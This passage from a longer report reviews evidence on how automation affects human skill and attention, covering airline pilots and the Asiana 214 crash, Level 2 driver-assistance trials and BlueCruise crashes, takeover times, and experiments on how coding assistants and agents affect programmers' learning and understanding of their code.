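Hand flying also takes thought. Expert pilots told Ebbatson that they use a mental model to predict what the aircraft will do. A large jet responds slowly, so a pilot who waits for the speed to fall before adding power is already late. Among the measures of flying accuracy, steadiness of airspeed was most closely related to recent practice. This suggests that pilots seem to keep the movements themselves and lose more of the anticipation and tracking they need to decide which movement to make and when. That distinction may describe the decay better than one between manual and mental skills.

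In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) had 24 airline pilots fly a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were current, eight had been away from flying for six to twelve months, and eight for one to two years. Those who had been away still understood the basics of flight controls and engines and remembered local details such as the terrain around Phoenix. They appeared to have lost more of their knowledge of the automation, including how the flight management system and the autopilot's modes affect each other. They also seemed to have become worse at gathering information, putting it together and making quick estimates, but not at planning or communicating.

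These findings are tentative because each group had eight pilots and the judgements were based largely on what the pilots said aloud. They also concern time away from flying, not time spent with automation. Half of the 24 pilots had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while it waits, but current pilots had as much trouble as those who had been away. Without the current pilots for comparison, researchers could easily have mistaken this trouble for a skill lost through disuse.

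### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco in clear weather hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. In its report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave a more complicated explanation than the one people often give, that the pilots had forgotten how to fly.

The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent mainly by eye. The captain at the controls had flown nearly 10,000 hours, but only about 43 in the 777, which he was still learning to fly. The instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time.

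The aircraft was too high, so the captain selected an autopilot mode to descend faster. The aircraft started to climb instead, because the crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In the mode he had selected, pulling the levers back also stopped the autothrottle from controlling the speed. He did not realise this and expected the autothrottle to add power when needed. The speed fell from the target of 137 knots to just over 100. The crew noticed the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until the aircraft was below 100 feet, which was too late.

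Confusion about automation modes is the best-supported explanation. The captain had unknowingly taken over control of the airspeed. The NTSB found that he misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together, and that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these systems inadequately. Hand-flying practice alone would not have closed this gap in what he had been taught about the automation.

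But the confusion need not have caused a crash. The airspeed was displayed in front of both pilots, and neither watched it closely enough. The NTSB listed this inadequate monitoring among the probable causes and thought that fatigue had probably worsened the crew's performance. That points to a lapse of attention, though it isn't clear how much came from trust in the autothrottle and how much from fatigue and a heavy workload.

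The case for skill decay is weaker. Asiana's policy emphasised full use of the automation and did not encourage pilots to fly by hand on passenger flights. The NTSB concluded that more hand flying would have helped the crew, and it also criticised the captain's training in visual approaches. He might have flown such approaches well years earlier and lost the skill, or he might never have learned to fly them in a 777. Because he had so few hours in the aircraft and his airline preferred automation, it seems at least as likely that he never learned. Investigators would have needed a record of how well he used to fly these approaches to establish decay.

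### Airline safety as automation spread

Flying became far safer over the decades in which cockpits became automated. According to Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Automation isn't the only cause, because engines, weather forecasts, collision warnings and training improved too. But Leonidov (2025), who argues for more hand flying in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, accepts that automation has made flying safer overall.

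In the accidents that remain, the crew's skill often might have mattered. Loss of control in flight is rare, but 27 of the 30 such accidents between 2012 and 2016 were fatal, killing 949 people. Leonidov counted 73 loss-of-control events on commercial jets from 2010 to 2024. In 41 of them, safety reports cited poor manual flying, slow recognition of what the aircraft was doing, or wrong control inputs. Those categories cover almost any mistake a crew could make at the controls, so the count doesn't show that the pilots' skills had declined.

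Leonidov also proposes a training schedule based partly on a rate of decay, and cites Casner and colleagues as finding that mental skills decline by about 30% over four months without practice. They reported no such decline. They tested their pilots only once, and the pilots were flying throughout. In their paper, mind-wandering was associated with roughly 30% of the variation in navigation errors, and four months was the length of the break in the 1971 experiment. None of the studies described here measured how fast skills decay in pilots who fly with automation every week, but regulators in the US and Europe already urge airlines to let pilots fly by hand.

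*GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a November 2026 warning from a US safety committee for private and other non-airline flying. The committee believes that reliance on autopilots and weaker hand flying contribute to crashes in which pilots fly into the ground without having lost control, though it credits newer cockpit technology with reducing the number of these crashes. It also notes that an autopilot can hold its course while ice builds up or the fuel becomes unbalanced, so the pilot may not notice the problem. The warning contains no measurements of pilots' skill.

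Flying can become safer even as pilots lose skill, because the number of accidents depends on how often crews face an emergency as well as on how well they handle it. If automation cut emergencies by 90% but made crews twice as likely to handle one badly, accidents would still fall by 80%. The result would be different if crews often had to take over. Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than most airlines would accept from pilots using an autopilot, although many of those interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes. The same decline in skill may therefore matter more for the engineer at the online shop than for a pilot, but she also gets more practice if she fixes some of the problems herself.

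## How attention lapses in Level 2 driving

A pilot whose automation fails may have several minutes to find the cause and take over, but a driver usually has seconds, according to Ben Morrison, a psychologist who studies both (Downes, 2025, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*). He also points out that pilots retrain when their aircraft gets new automation, while drivers don't have to retrain when their car does.

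In ordinary driving, steering keeps people looking at the road, because a car drifts soon after its driver looks away. Level 2 automation keeps the car in its lane, so a driver can look down at a phone for several seconds without it drifting. Almost every time, nothing bad happens, so it's easy to look down for longer the next time. But the driver still has to notice what the automation misses, such as a stopped car or a lane closure. A disengaged driver notices these later and knows less about the surrounding traffic when they have to act.

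Drivers may not realise that their attention is lapsing. Morrison and his colleagues had people drive about six kilometres in a simulator, with and without automation. With automation, people rated their own awareness higher but travelled further before reacting to hazards, both those they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

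### A month with lane centring

The best-known evidence from real roads comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They lent Boston-area volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks and filmed them driving it. The car had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead. It also had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds lane centring and requires the driver to keep hold of the wheel. After about 90 minutes of training, the researchers asked the volunteers to drive as they would in their own car.

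IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally reported that the first ten drivers became more than twice as likely to disengage from driving over a month of using Pilot Assist. It also reported that, by the end of the month, they were over 12 times as likely to drive hands-free with the system on as in manual driving. The researchers then found errors in their video coding and recoded all the footage. The corrected figures are more than 3 times and 17 times, respectively.

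In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) studied those ten drivers (group A) again, along with 19 others. Volvo dealers had updated the cars' software twice during the project, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups. They recorded when a driver was using a phone or the car's screen, eating, grooming or handling an object, and when both hands were off the wheel. They included only driving above 25 mph on motorway-type roads.

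| Group and driving mode | Distracted, weeks 1–2 | Distracted, weeks 3–4 | Hands off, weeks 1–2 | Hands off, weeks 3–4 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A, manual | 12.1% | 16.8% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| A, Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 18.8% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| B, manual | 12.8% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| B, Pilot Assist | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| C, manual | 15.2% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| C, Pilot Assist | 31.8% | 33.7% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

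In group A, the share of driving time with Pilot Assist that drivers spent distracted more than tripled, mainly because they had been unusually careful at first. By the second half of the month, they were distracted only slightly more with the system on than when they drove manually. The estimated increase was also too imprecise to be statistically significant.

The 17-fold figure for hands-off driving compares the odds of driving hands-free with Pilot Assist to the odds when driving manually in the last two weeks. It is statistically significant, but the plausible range runs from about 3 to 88. The ten drivers together used Pilot Assist for only about an hour in that period, so the 6.2% of that time they drove hands-free comes to less than four minutes.

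Group B's drivers also became more distracted as they got used to the system, but most of the increase came from activities such as eating and grooming. They almost never let go of the wheel or handled a phone. This finding is also based on very little data, just over half an hour of driving with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month.

Group C's drivers used Pilot Assist far more, for about 26 hours in total, and were distracted about a third of that time from the start. They had the newest software, but the researchers also recruited people who drove more on highways and gave them training that stressed the system's benefits. Any of these differences could explain the early distraction. The odds of distraction were significantly higher than in manual driving in the first two weeks, but not after that.

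Drivers also chose when to switch the system on. If they did so on quiet stretches, where they might have been disengaged anyway, the comparison with manual driving exaggerates the effect of the automation. Adaptive cruise control provides a check, because people presumably choose quiet stretches for that too. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, the paper on the first ten drivers, reports that people using cruise control alone were no more disengaged than when driving manually. In the larger sample, cruise control's effects were smaller than Pilot Assist's and went in both directions. These results make it more likely that automating the steering matters, though outside group C, drivers in these trials used cruise control alone for only a few hours.

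However, Reagan and colleagues cite a study that retested drivers after six weeks with partial automation and found that their mental workload was higher with the system on than in manual driving. In another on-road experiment, researchers strapped a giant pink teddy bear to a car to test what drivers noticed. People new to Level 2 systems remembered less about the bear with the automation on than with it off, while people used to such systems remembered more. Experience may therefore free some drivers to watch the road better, at least when they know they are in an experiment, but the month-long trials show that many drivers use the freed attention for something else.

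### Learning to satisfy the reminder

A car's reminders to pay attention have to be based on something the car can measure. In another IIHS and MIT trial, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot relied on a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no force for a while, the car displayed a reminder, then sounded increasingly urgent alarms, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

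IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports 3,858 warnings over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough. Drivers typically responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those 72 ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

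Between the first and fourth weeks, first reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, while escalations fell by 64%. Escalations alone were a misleading measure of attention, because video showed that in the seconds around each reminder, drivers were looking away, doing other things and driving with both hands off the wheel more often than before. They also let go of the wheel again sooner once the reminder stopped. They had learned how long they could wait and what movement would stop the reminder. The trial is weaker evidence about the rest of each journey, because the analysis of distraction covered only the reminders and the ten seconds on either side.

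The testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's coding experiment may have done something similar. In both cases, a person can give the required response without checking what they are supposed to check.

Some drivers don't seem to believe they need to watch the road. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of three systems, around 200 for each. It found that 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, and its advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song, so the design and marketing may have encouraged this belief. The owners also differed, with Super Cruise owners mostly men over 50 and ProPILOT owners more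 mixed. The survey measured what people said they were comfortable with, which isn't necessarily how they drive, but many said they had needed to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been.

### A takeover, second by second

Suppose a driver is using a hands-free system on a motorway, holding a coffee, when the car signals that automated steering is ending. He has to notice the alert, look up, get a hand to the wheel, work out what the traffic is doing, choose a response and make it, then settle back into driving. Some of these steps overlap, and they take very different amounts of time.

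In a month-long study, 14 people drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise on real roads. The automation disengaged 265 times in about 5,500 miles, and the researchers could analyse 187 of these events. The table combines the study's averages with an estimate from *Transition to manual*, a simulator experiment by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014).

| Time after the alert | What drivers do | Where measured |
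| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 0.3 seconds | Their gaze starts to shift, mostly to the instrument display | Cadillac on real roads |
| 0.6 seconds | They start moving their hands to the wheel | Cadillac on real roads |
| 1.5 seconds | Most have at least one hand on the wheel | Cadillac on real roads |
| 1.8 seconds | They take over the steering, if a hand was already on the wheel | Cadillac on real roads |
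| 2.4 seconds | They take over the steering, if both hands were off the wheel | Cadillac on real roads |
| 6.1 seconds | Their gaze starts to return to the road | Cadillac on real roads |
| About 15 seconds | They have resumed control, judging by the car's movements and their eyes | Simulator |

Drivers had their hands back on the wheel several seconds before their glances returned to normal. Before the alert, about 80% of the Cadillac drivers' glances were at the road. Just afterwards, that share fell to 69%, while glances at the instrument display rose from 6% to 24%. The drivers were probably checking what the automation was still doing. In 89% of these events, the car still controlled its own speed after it stopped steering, so drivers needed to know which task they had to take over. But at 70 mph a car travels about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds, and the driver spends part of that distance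 reading a display.

Most of these disengagements happened in daylight on dry roads, and Super Cruise kept centring the car until the driver steered. The drivers therefore had more help than they would have had in a failure without warning.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis with the largest collection of takeover times. It covers 129 studies and 520 average times, each from one experimental condition. Takeover time runs from an alert or a critical event, such as a car braking ahead, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. In the Level 2 conditions, where the driver was supposed to be watching, the average was 2.14 seconds.

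In the same study, drivers who had been holding a device took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over than those who had not. Drivers whose eyes had been closed took 1.19 seconds longer than those who had stayed alert, though few studies tested this. People were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Some of that improvement may come from skill and some from expecting to have to take over.

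Drivers take longer to resume control when nothing is urgent, because they can check their mirrors or adjust their seat first, so a longer time doesn't always mean that the driver struggled. In a simulator study described in The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, 26 people took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast drivers can take over and how fast they have reason to, and suggest that this difference may explain why they found no clear effect of age.

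A fast takeover can still be dangerous, because some drivers who have little time or are mentally busy react quickly but brake or steer too hard. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles, mostly about Level 3 cars that ask the driver to take over. They distinguish between getting ready to act, for example by putting a hand on the wheel, and the first deliberate steering or braking. The time to get ready varies little between situations, probably because getting ready is largely a reflex. The time to a deliberate response depends much more on the driver and the traffic. A car that checks only for a hand on the wheel therefore measures the part of the takeover that least indicates whether the driver understands the situation.

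Drivers make their first deliberate response well before they return to normal driving. In one simulator experiment, drivers with a heavier mental load during automation took up to 22 seconds to return to their normal lane-keeping. In research on real roads, drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as they do in manual driving.

Averages also understate the danger because crashes depend on the slowest drivers. Most drivers take over quickly, but a few take far longer. Zhang and colleagues also note that the averages exclude drivers who never responded. But nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers are in no real danger, and some tests on real roads have recorded faster responses. For a Level 2 driver, the bigger problem may be that there is no alert. The car doesn't warn about hazards it hasn't detected, so the driver has to notice them first,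 and someone looking at a phone may not notice in time.

### Two crashes in which nobody took over

The NTSB's final report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (March 2026), covers two crashes that happened within nine days of each other in 2024. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain highways. The NTSB found no record that the driver or the car braked or steered before either impact.

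In San Antonio, a Ford Mach-E travelling at almost 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane at night, killing the Honda's driver. A car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the Honda moments earlier. The NTSB concluded that the Ford driver was distracted, probably by the navigation display, and relied too much on the automation.

BlueCruise used a camera to track the driver's eyes, but it gave an alert only if the driver looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time. At 75 mph, a car travels nearly 170 metres in five seconds. Any brief glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could look mostly at the screen without setting off the alert. The Tesla drivers had learned of the equivalent gap in their system through experience, but the NTSB does not suggest that the San Antonio driver glanced up on purpose to reset the timer.

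Above 65 mph, the car's cruise control doesn't slow down for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can misidentify signs and bridges as stopped cars, and braking for them would endanger the traffic behind. The driver could hardly have known about this limit, because the owner's manual warns that cruise control isn't a crash-avoidance system but doesn't mention it. The car also had automatic emergency braking, but Ford said it would not expect that system to react to a stationary car in such conditions. Someone who had watched the car slow smoothly behind moving traffic for months could reasonably expect it to stop for the Honda, and might not feel any urgency even after seeing the Honda ahead.

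The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about automation, because the driver's impairment and speed could have caused it in any car. Alcohol had impaired her, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. She was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone when she hit two stopped cars, killing both their drivers. The NTSB thought that she had probably been using her phone and had relied too much on the system. The camera could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it.

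Ford noted in a statement to CNN, reported by the local broadcaster KTVZ, that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is consistent with the NTSB's criticism of how Ford designed the system. NHTSA, the road-safety agency, had three open investigations into BlueCruise when the journalist David Shepardson reported on the NTSB's findings.

Neither driver reached the second step of a takeover. The crashes therefore show what can happen when nobody notices a hazard, but not how well either driver could have braked or steered around one.

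### Does Level 2 driving prevent crashes?

Investigators look into crashes, so they miss the occasions when lane centring kept a tired driver on the road. Researchers have to compare crash rates to find out whether Level 2 systems make driving safer overall.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, examined police-reported crashes involving certain Nissan and BMW models. Compared with Nissan Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, Rogues with just a collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction was 54% for Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control and 62% for those with ProPILOT Assist, so the simpler features explain most of the 62% reduction. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist and a separate lane-departure feature also had 44% fewer crashes in which a car left its lane.

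Cicchino doubted that ProPILOT Assist was responsible for the rest. If it were, the benefit should have been largest on motorways, where people mostly use the system, but it was just as large on slower roads. Below 37 mph, the system's lane centring works only behind another vehicle. The difference in crash rates was also greatest in the dark, and the Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights. For the BMWs, she looked only at lane-departure crashes and found no significant effect.

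Insurance claims show a similar pattern. IIHS (2024) reports that emergency braking and collision warnings reduced claims for damage to other vehicles by 8% for the Nissans and 13% for the BMWs and Minis. Partial automation brought no clear further reduction for either group. IIHS's president compared partial automation to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats.

Level 2 automation could still make driving safer or more dangerous, despite these results. Neither data set records whether the system was on when a car crashed. Most owners use it only occasionally, so even a large effect on those journeys could be too diluted to detect in data covering all journeys. Better lane-keeping may also prevent some crashes while distraction causes about as many. The cars date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better, or worse if they lead drivers to stop watching the road.

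The NTSB found that US law doesn't require cars to record what their partial automation was doing before a crash, and that the crash reports manufacturers send to NHTSA are probably incomplete. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), 11 of the first 14 systems tested got the lowest rating for their safeguards against driver inattention and misuse.

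### Have drivers lost any skill?

The evidence so far is about attention. The Volvo and Tesla trials recorded what people did with their eyes and hands while the automation was on. They did not test whether, after four weeks, people drove worse without it than they had before. The takeover studies come closer to testing driving skill because the driver has to steer or brake, but they measure the first moments after automation, when even a skilled driver may perform badly because they weren't watching the road.

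In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues describe earlier simulator studies in which people who had just used automation drove worse, responded later and swerved more sharply than people who had been driving manually. These effects seemed to be worse after longer periods of automation. But they followed a single drive, which is too short for a skill to decay, and Pipkorn and colleagues noted that nobody knew how far they applied on real roads.

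The experiments closest to a direct test measure driving before, during and after people use an assistance system. Miller did this with a lane-keeping system in a simulator in *Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems*. In one published experiment of this kind, drivers wandered more within their lane after researchers took the system away than before they first used it. They also had less time to avoid a collision than drivers who had never had the system, and found driving more mentally demanding than when the system was on. The researchers warned of skill atrophy.

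That conclusion may be too strong. People used to a car that corrects small drifts may stop correcting them, and may need a while to start again once the system is gone. This would be a change of habit, and it might disappear after an hour or two of normal driving, whereas a lost skill would take longer to relearn. Researchers would have to keep testing people after removing the system to tell the two apart. The experiment also tested only lane keeping in a simulator, whereas owners use Level 2 systems for months or years.

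Basic skills such as holding a lane will also probably decay little, because people with Level 2 cars still do much of their own driving. The Volvo volunteers drove manually for more than three-fifths of their time on motorways, and presumably did nearly all their own driving on other roads. The pilots in the Boeing 747 study had far less practice at working without their automation.

Less common skills may be more vulnerable, and Level 2 systems seem more likely to weaken drivers' ability to spot trouble early on a motorway than their emergency skills. Drivers practise spotting trouble whenever they watch traffic closely, which automation makes easier to skip. Ordinary driving gives them little practice at emergency braking or swerving around a stopped car, even without automation, so it's hard to say how much Level 2 systems would take away. The Macquarie drivers reacted more slowly to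 hazards under automation, but the researchers measured them during the automated drive, not after months of using automation. A useful test would give regular Level 2 users and similar drivers without such a system the same manual motorway drive, before and after a year, and compare how soon they spotted each hazard.

Someone who does most of their early motorway driving with lane centring on might never become good at reading traffic at speed. The Volvo trials can't show whether this happens, because they followed experienced adults for four weeks and included no learners.

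## How coding assistants affect learning and understanding

Programmers keep learning long after their training because each new job brings unfamiliar tools and code. They learn much of it by struggling to get something to work, and a coding assistant can now do that work for them. To measure the missed learning, researchers can give people a task new to all of them, let a random half use AI, and then test everyone without it.

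### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran such an experiment with 52 programmers. All had used the programming language Python for more than a year, and over half had been coding for at least seven years. But none had used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that lets a program do several things at once.

After a warm-up exercise, participants had up to 35 minutes to write two programs. The first was a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and the second looked up records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions, a short explanation of the concepts and access to web search. Half also had a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible.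 According to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported Shen's work through a fellowship, they also told participants that a quiz would follow.

Nobody could use AI for the quiz, which tested whether people could find errors in Trio code, work out what a piece of code did, and explain the ideas behind the library. It had no code-writing questions, because a web search or an AI can easily correct small syntax errors.

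The AI group scored 50% on average and the group without AI scored 67%. The standardised difference, Cohen's d, was 0.74, so an average member of the group without AI would have outscored roughly 77% of the AI users. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points, which isn't quite consistent with those averages. The small sample is a bigger source of uncertainty. With 26 people in each group, the result is compatible with a true d from about 0.2, a small effect, to about 1.3, a very large one.

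AI users finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. AI did help people finish, though. All 26 AI users completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more errors to fix. Their median was three, compared with one for the AI users. Many errors were mistyped names, but others were hard to fix without understanding the Trio concepts that the quiz tested. One example was a warning that part of the program had never run because nothing told the program to wait for it. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary the number of errors to test it, and they hadn't planned the comparison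 between types of question.

If the debugging result holds up, it matters for takeovers, because debugging is mostly diagnosis. In June, the engineer at the online shop could probably follow what each line of the agent's code did, but she had trouble working out which line was wrong.

The group without AI had the higher average at every level of experience, although only four participants had been coding for three years or less. Anthropic's summary describes the participants as mostly junior, which doesn't match the paper's figures. The result therefore applies to experienced programmers too, but only when they are learning something new. It doesn't show whether AI weakens the skills they already have.

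In another experiment, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) gave 55 people a programming task, 29 of them with AI. The AI users scored 89% on the task, compared with 69% for the others. On a quiz immediately afterwards about what they had worked on, the AI users scored 41%, compared with 53%. The gap was about the same 48 hours later, so the AI users had taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. Just after the session, 48% of them could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 85% of those who had worked without AI.

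### Six ways of using the assistant

Some AI users in the Trio experiment learned more than others. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 into six patterns of use, based on what they asked the AI and how much they relied on its answers.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
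| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Growing reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | Kept asking the AI to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

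The 12 people in the first three patterns averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. These results don't prove that AI does no harm to people who ask it for explanations.

These figures can't support that conclusion. The groups had between two and seven members, and the 86% depends on two people. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming, consider the groups too small to provide strong evidence. The participants also chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already half-understood the topic would find it easier to ask a good conceptual question, while someone who was lost might keep pasting in error messages. The people who relied on AI for debugging took the longest and scored the lowest, as one would expect if they had been struggling from the start. Anthropic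 also says the analysis doesn't establish that the patterns of use caused the scores.

A comparison between typing and pasting has the same weakness. Nine AI users pasted in the assistant's code, and nine others typed it out by hand. Those who typed took about as long as people without AI, but scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted. Spending longer on the task apparently did not raise scores when the extra time went on copying.

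The group without AI reported learning more. Several AI users wrote afterwards that they wished they had paid closer attention to how Trio worked, and one admitted to having been "lazy".

### Understanding code that an agent wrote

The assistant in the Trio experiment answered questions in a chat window, so users had to put the code in place themselves, whereas a coding agent edits the files directly. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, compared an agent with a deliberately limited chatbot. Both groups had AI, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of two autonomy levels than to a test of AI against no AI.

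The participants were 54 computer science students at two US colleges. They had 50 minutes to build a web page for a game like noughts and crosses, played on a five-by-five board, in which each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column. Half, chosen at random, worked with an agent that edited their code, summarised the changes and let them accept or reject them. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only general examples of at most five lines. The chatbot users did most of the work, which made them operators under the five roles described earlier. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model.

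Agent users finished faster, and their games met more of the requirements. All the students then answered unannounced questions about their own code. They could see only the short pieces of code shown in the questions.

| What the question asked | Agent users | Chatbot users |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
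| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The widest gap between the agent users and the chatbot users was in recognising their own code. The agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. This was partly to be expected, since the chatbot users had typed or adapted the code themselves. The gap also matters less in practice, because an engineer who has forgotten what her code looks like can open the file.

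The results on the third question are more worrying. More than a third of the time, agent users couldn't pick out the purpose of code from a program they had just submitted, even with the code in front of them.

On the fourth question, which comes closest to diagnosis, the two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the game behaved even though they didn't know the code. If the second explanation is right, agent users kept a useful part of the understanding needed to take over. Each student answered at most three questions of this kind, too few for the experiment to distinguish between the two explanations.

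#### Extending the game

The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button, this time all using the limited chatbot. The two groups did about equally well, although the agent users should have done worse if poor understanding is a handicap. The agent users did an estimated 4 percentage points better, with a plausible range from 16 points worse to 24 points better.

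Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects that cancelled out. The agent gave its users better code to start from, which raised their scores on the second task by an estimated 18 points, but they understood that code less well, which lowered their scores by about 20. When the researchers controlled for the quality of each student's first version, the agent users scored lower.

This reversal is weaker evidence than the comparison between the full groups, because the researchers could randomly assign the tools but not the quality of the first version. A student who builds a good game from five-line examples is probably a better programmer than one who builds an equally good game with an agent, so comparing the two makes the agent look worse than it is. The researchers accounted for students' scores on a 12-question test of background knowledge, but so short a test can't capture every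 difference in ability.

The safest reading is that the agent users understood less of their code but could still extend it about as well, at least for 20 minutes. They might do worse in a takeover, because they did well partly by inheriting code that worked, and an engineer has to take over when the code has stopped working.

#### Good work as a poor guide to understanding

Among students who used the chatbot, those with stronger backgrounds built better first versions. Nearly everyone who used the agent built a good first version, but students with weaker backgrounds still understood less of it. A manager who saw only the agent users' finished games would have had little idea which students could explain their own.

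Students who reviewed the agent's edits still scored lower than chatbot users on the questions about their code. The seven who at some point accepted changes file by file scored 78%, compared with the chatbot users' average of about 84%. The 20 who clicked "Accept All" scored 66%, and the six who typed their next request, which accepted the changes automatically, scored 62%. The careful reviewers also knew more to begin with, so their reviewing may not explain why they scored higher than the other agent users. These results fit the earlier point that a more cautious permission mode makes users check more but doesn't make them write anything.

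Asking for explanations seemed less helpful here than in the Trio experiment. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, slightly below the 65% of those who copied the task's requirements into the prompt. Students who told the agent in technical terms what to change scored highest, at 74%. Some students may have asked for an explanation because they were confused, and others may have used technical terms because they already knew what the code should look like. Asking for explanations is one of the most obvious rules for using AI well, and the two experiments gave different results on it, which is a reason for caution about drawing such rules from either one.

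The students judged their own understanding reasonably well. Agent users rated theirs lower than chatbot users did, and in both groups the ratings tracked the test scores. One agent user wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." The students still preferred the agent to the chatbot. When asked what they would like for future tasks, even the chatbot users rated the agent 3.9 out of 5 and the chatbot 2.7. They rated the option of switching between the two 4.1.

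That preference is understandable. The agent users got a better game in less time and could extend it about as well afterwards, so they could see no harm from their poor understanding.

### Knowing a program and knowing how to program

Shen and Tamkin tested a general skill, since someone who understands Trio can use it in their next project. Balepur and colleagues tested whether students understood one program that they had just made. They draw this distinction themselves, and it matters because people can have either kind of knowledge without the other. An excellent programmer knows nothing about a company's code on her first day, while a colleague who has looked after the same service for ten years may know all its quirks but struggle with any other.

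In June, the engineer needed general skill to test a suspicion, but she also needed to know details of this service, such as where it stored an order until the payment went through.

A good programmer can learn an unfamiliar program by reading it, and can ask an agent to explain it, provided the agent isn't the one that has misunderstood the fault. This may take her hours or days, which is a problem only if the shop is losing orders in the meantime. Learning to diagnose faults takes much longer and requires more than reading one program.

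Unlike a general skill, knowledge of a program goes out of date whenever someone changes it. The faster an agent changes the code, the more an engineer has to read to keep up. She is in a similar position to the operators Bainbridge described, who needed time in the control room before a shift to find out what the process was doing.

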